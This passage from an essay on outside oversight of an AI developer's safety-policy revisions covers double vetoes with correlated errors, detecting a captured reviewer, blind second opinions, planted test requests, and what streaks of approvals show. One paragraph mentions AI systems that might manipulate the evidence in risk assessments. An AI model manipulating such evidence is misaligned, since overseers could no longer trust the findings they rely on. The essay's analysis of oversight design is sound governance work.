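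Trustees also need to read the unredacted opinion. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may justify withholding the evidence from the public, but not from a body that has to consent.

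### Two vetoes

The company could also require both bodies to consent. Whether that helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If each makes a given mistake with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, both make it with probability *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose each body agrees to 20% of bad requests and refuses 10% of good ones. The last two rows of the table apply these rates to 100 requests, 20 of them bad.

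| | One body | Two bodies, independent errors | Two bodies, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a bad request passes | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Chance that a good request fails | 10% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Bad requests that pass, out of 20 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Good requests that fail, out of 80 | 8 | 15.2 | 11.6 |

A second veto whose errors are independent of the first's stops 3.2 more bad requests but blocks 7.2 more good ones. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both numbers halve. Either way, the second veto is worth adding only if approving a bad request does more than 2.25 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

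The earlier example for society easily meets that condition, since the net harm from approving the risky revision was nine times the harm from refusing a harmless one. For a small change to a testing schedule, the ratio could be much lower, and one veto would be enough. Correlation also makes the second body less worthwhile, because it costs just as much to run but changes half as many outcomes.

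Both bodies are more likely to make the same errors when they rely on the same data, experts or funder. If the company sends both the results of a misleading test, both are likely to be misled, even if they are independent of each other. To prevent this, each body should run at least one test of its own design.

Shared experts are hard to avoid in such a small field. Beth Barnes, for example, founded METR and might advise the companies' planned standards body, so she could influence both decisions if each organization held a veto. A charity that funded both could also influence them without asking for anything, because each would know the charity's views on AI risk.

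AI models could be another source of shared error. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and warns that these systems might manipulate the evidence. If two bodies use the same model to read thousands of pages of logs, both could miss whatever the model fails to flag. They should use models from different developers and write down their provisional decisions before talking to each other.

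### Signs that the party still works

After the appointment, someone other than the company has to check whether the party is still doing its job. Counting refusals is the easiest check, but a low count could mean either that the party is captured or that the company no longer sends it bad requests. Withdrawn requests and the conditions the party attaches to its approvals help distinguish the two. If the company often narrows a request, or drops it after the party asks for more evidence, the party is having an effect even if it has never refused anything.

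METR (2026), for example, published its original review of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports together with an updated one, which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make. A count of favourable and unfavourable reviews would miss those changes. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons of most versions of its policy, and the outside party could publish a similar comparison between what the company asked for and what took effect. The party should also log informal talks held before a request, because a company may learn in private what the party will accept.

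Conditions can also be for show. The company could ask for more than it wants and let the party bargain it down, so a useful check is whether each condition made the company do anything it had not already planned.

Published reasons are useful only if the party controls what it publishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither. The reviewers made minor edits after hearing from the company but changed none of their conclusions. They expected the terms to be different in future. An outside party should never accept a publication veto, since the public would see its criticism only when the company allowed it. It could accept redactions of secrets if it may disclose each redaction and say whether its decision depended on the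 hidden material. In its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A small body will have few job moves, so it is better to examine each one than to count them. If someone leaves to join the company, a reviewer can check which requests they handled in their last year and whether their advice became more lenient after they began discussing a job with the company. People who leave to work for a critic of the company should get the same check.

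A blind second opinion gives better evidence than any of these. A separate team receives the same file and reaches its own decision without knowing what the party decided. If the party regularly agrees to changes that the team would refuse, the party may have become too lenient. The team could also be too strict, so an experienced third person should read both sets of reasons.

A reviewer could also plant a bad request to see whether the party catches it. US investigators tested airport security this way in 2015 and reportedly got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A planted request to loosen a framework would be harder to disguise, especially from a party whose staff work inside the company. An old request with one altered test result might work if the party didn't recognise it.

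### What an unbroken record of approval shows

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and still listed the July version as current in early December. If the company had referred all eight revisions to an outside party and the party had agreed every time, critics would call the party a rubber stamp.

They might be right, but eight approvals in a row would not prove it. A party that refuses one request in five, on average, would still approve eight in a row with a probability of 0.8⁸, or 17%. One that refuses one in ten would do so 43% of the time. For the party that refuses one in five, the probability falls below 5% only after 14 approvals in a row, which would take about five years at the pace of those eight revisions. Individual loosenings are more frequent than revisions, but most are small, and a party could handle those well and still give way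 on a major rewrite.

A record of approvals is more suspicious when more of the requests deserved a refusal. Suppose we start out thinking the party is equally likely to be captured, in which case it agrees to everything, or sound, in which case it refuses one request in five. After eight approvals and no refusals, the chance that it is captured rises from 50% to 86%. But if the company sends mostly reasonable requests, so that a sound party would refuse only one in 20, the chance rises only to 60%.

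Blind second opinions can give an estimate of that missing number, which the approval record cannot supply. Three a year would produce evidence slowly. If a captured party agreed to everything and one request in five deserved a refusal, three random checks would have a 49% chance of including at least one bad approval, and six checks over two years would have a 74% chance. The checkers should therefore always include the year's most important loosening and choose the other cases at random.
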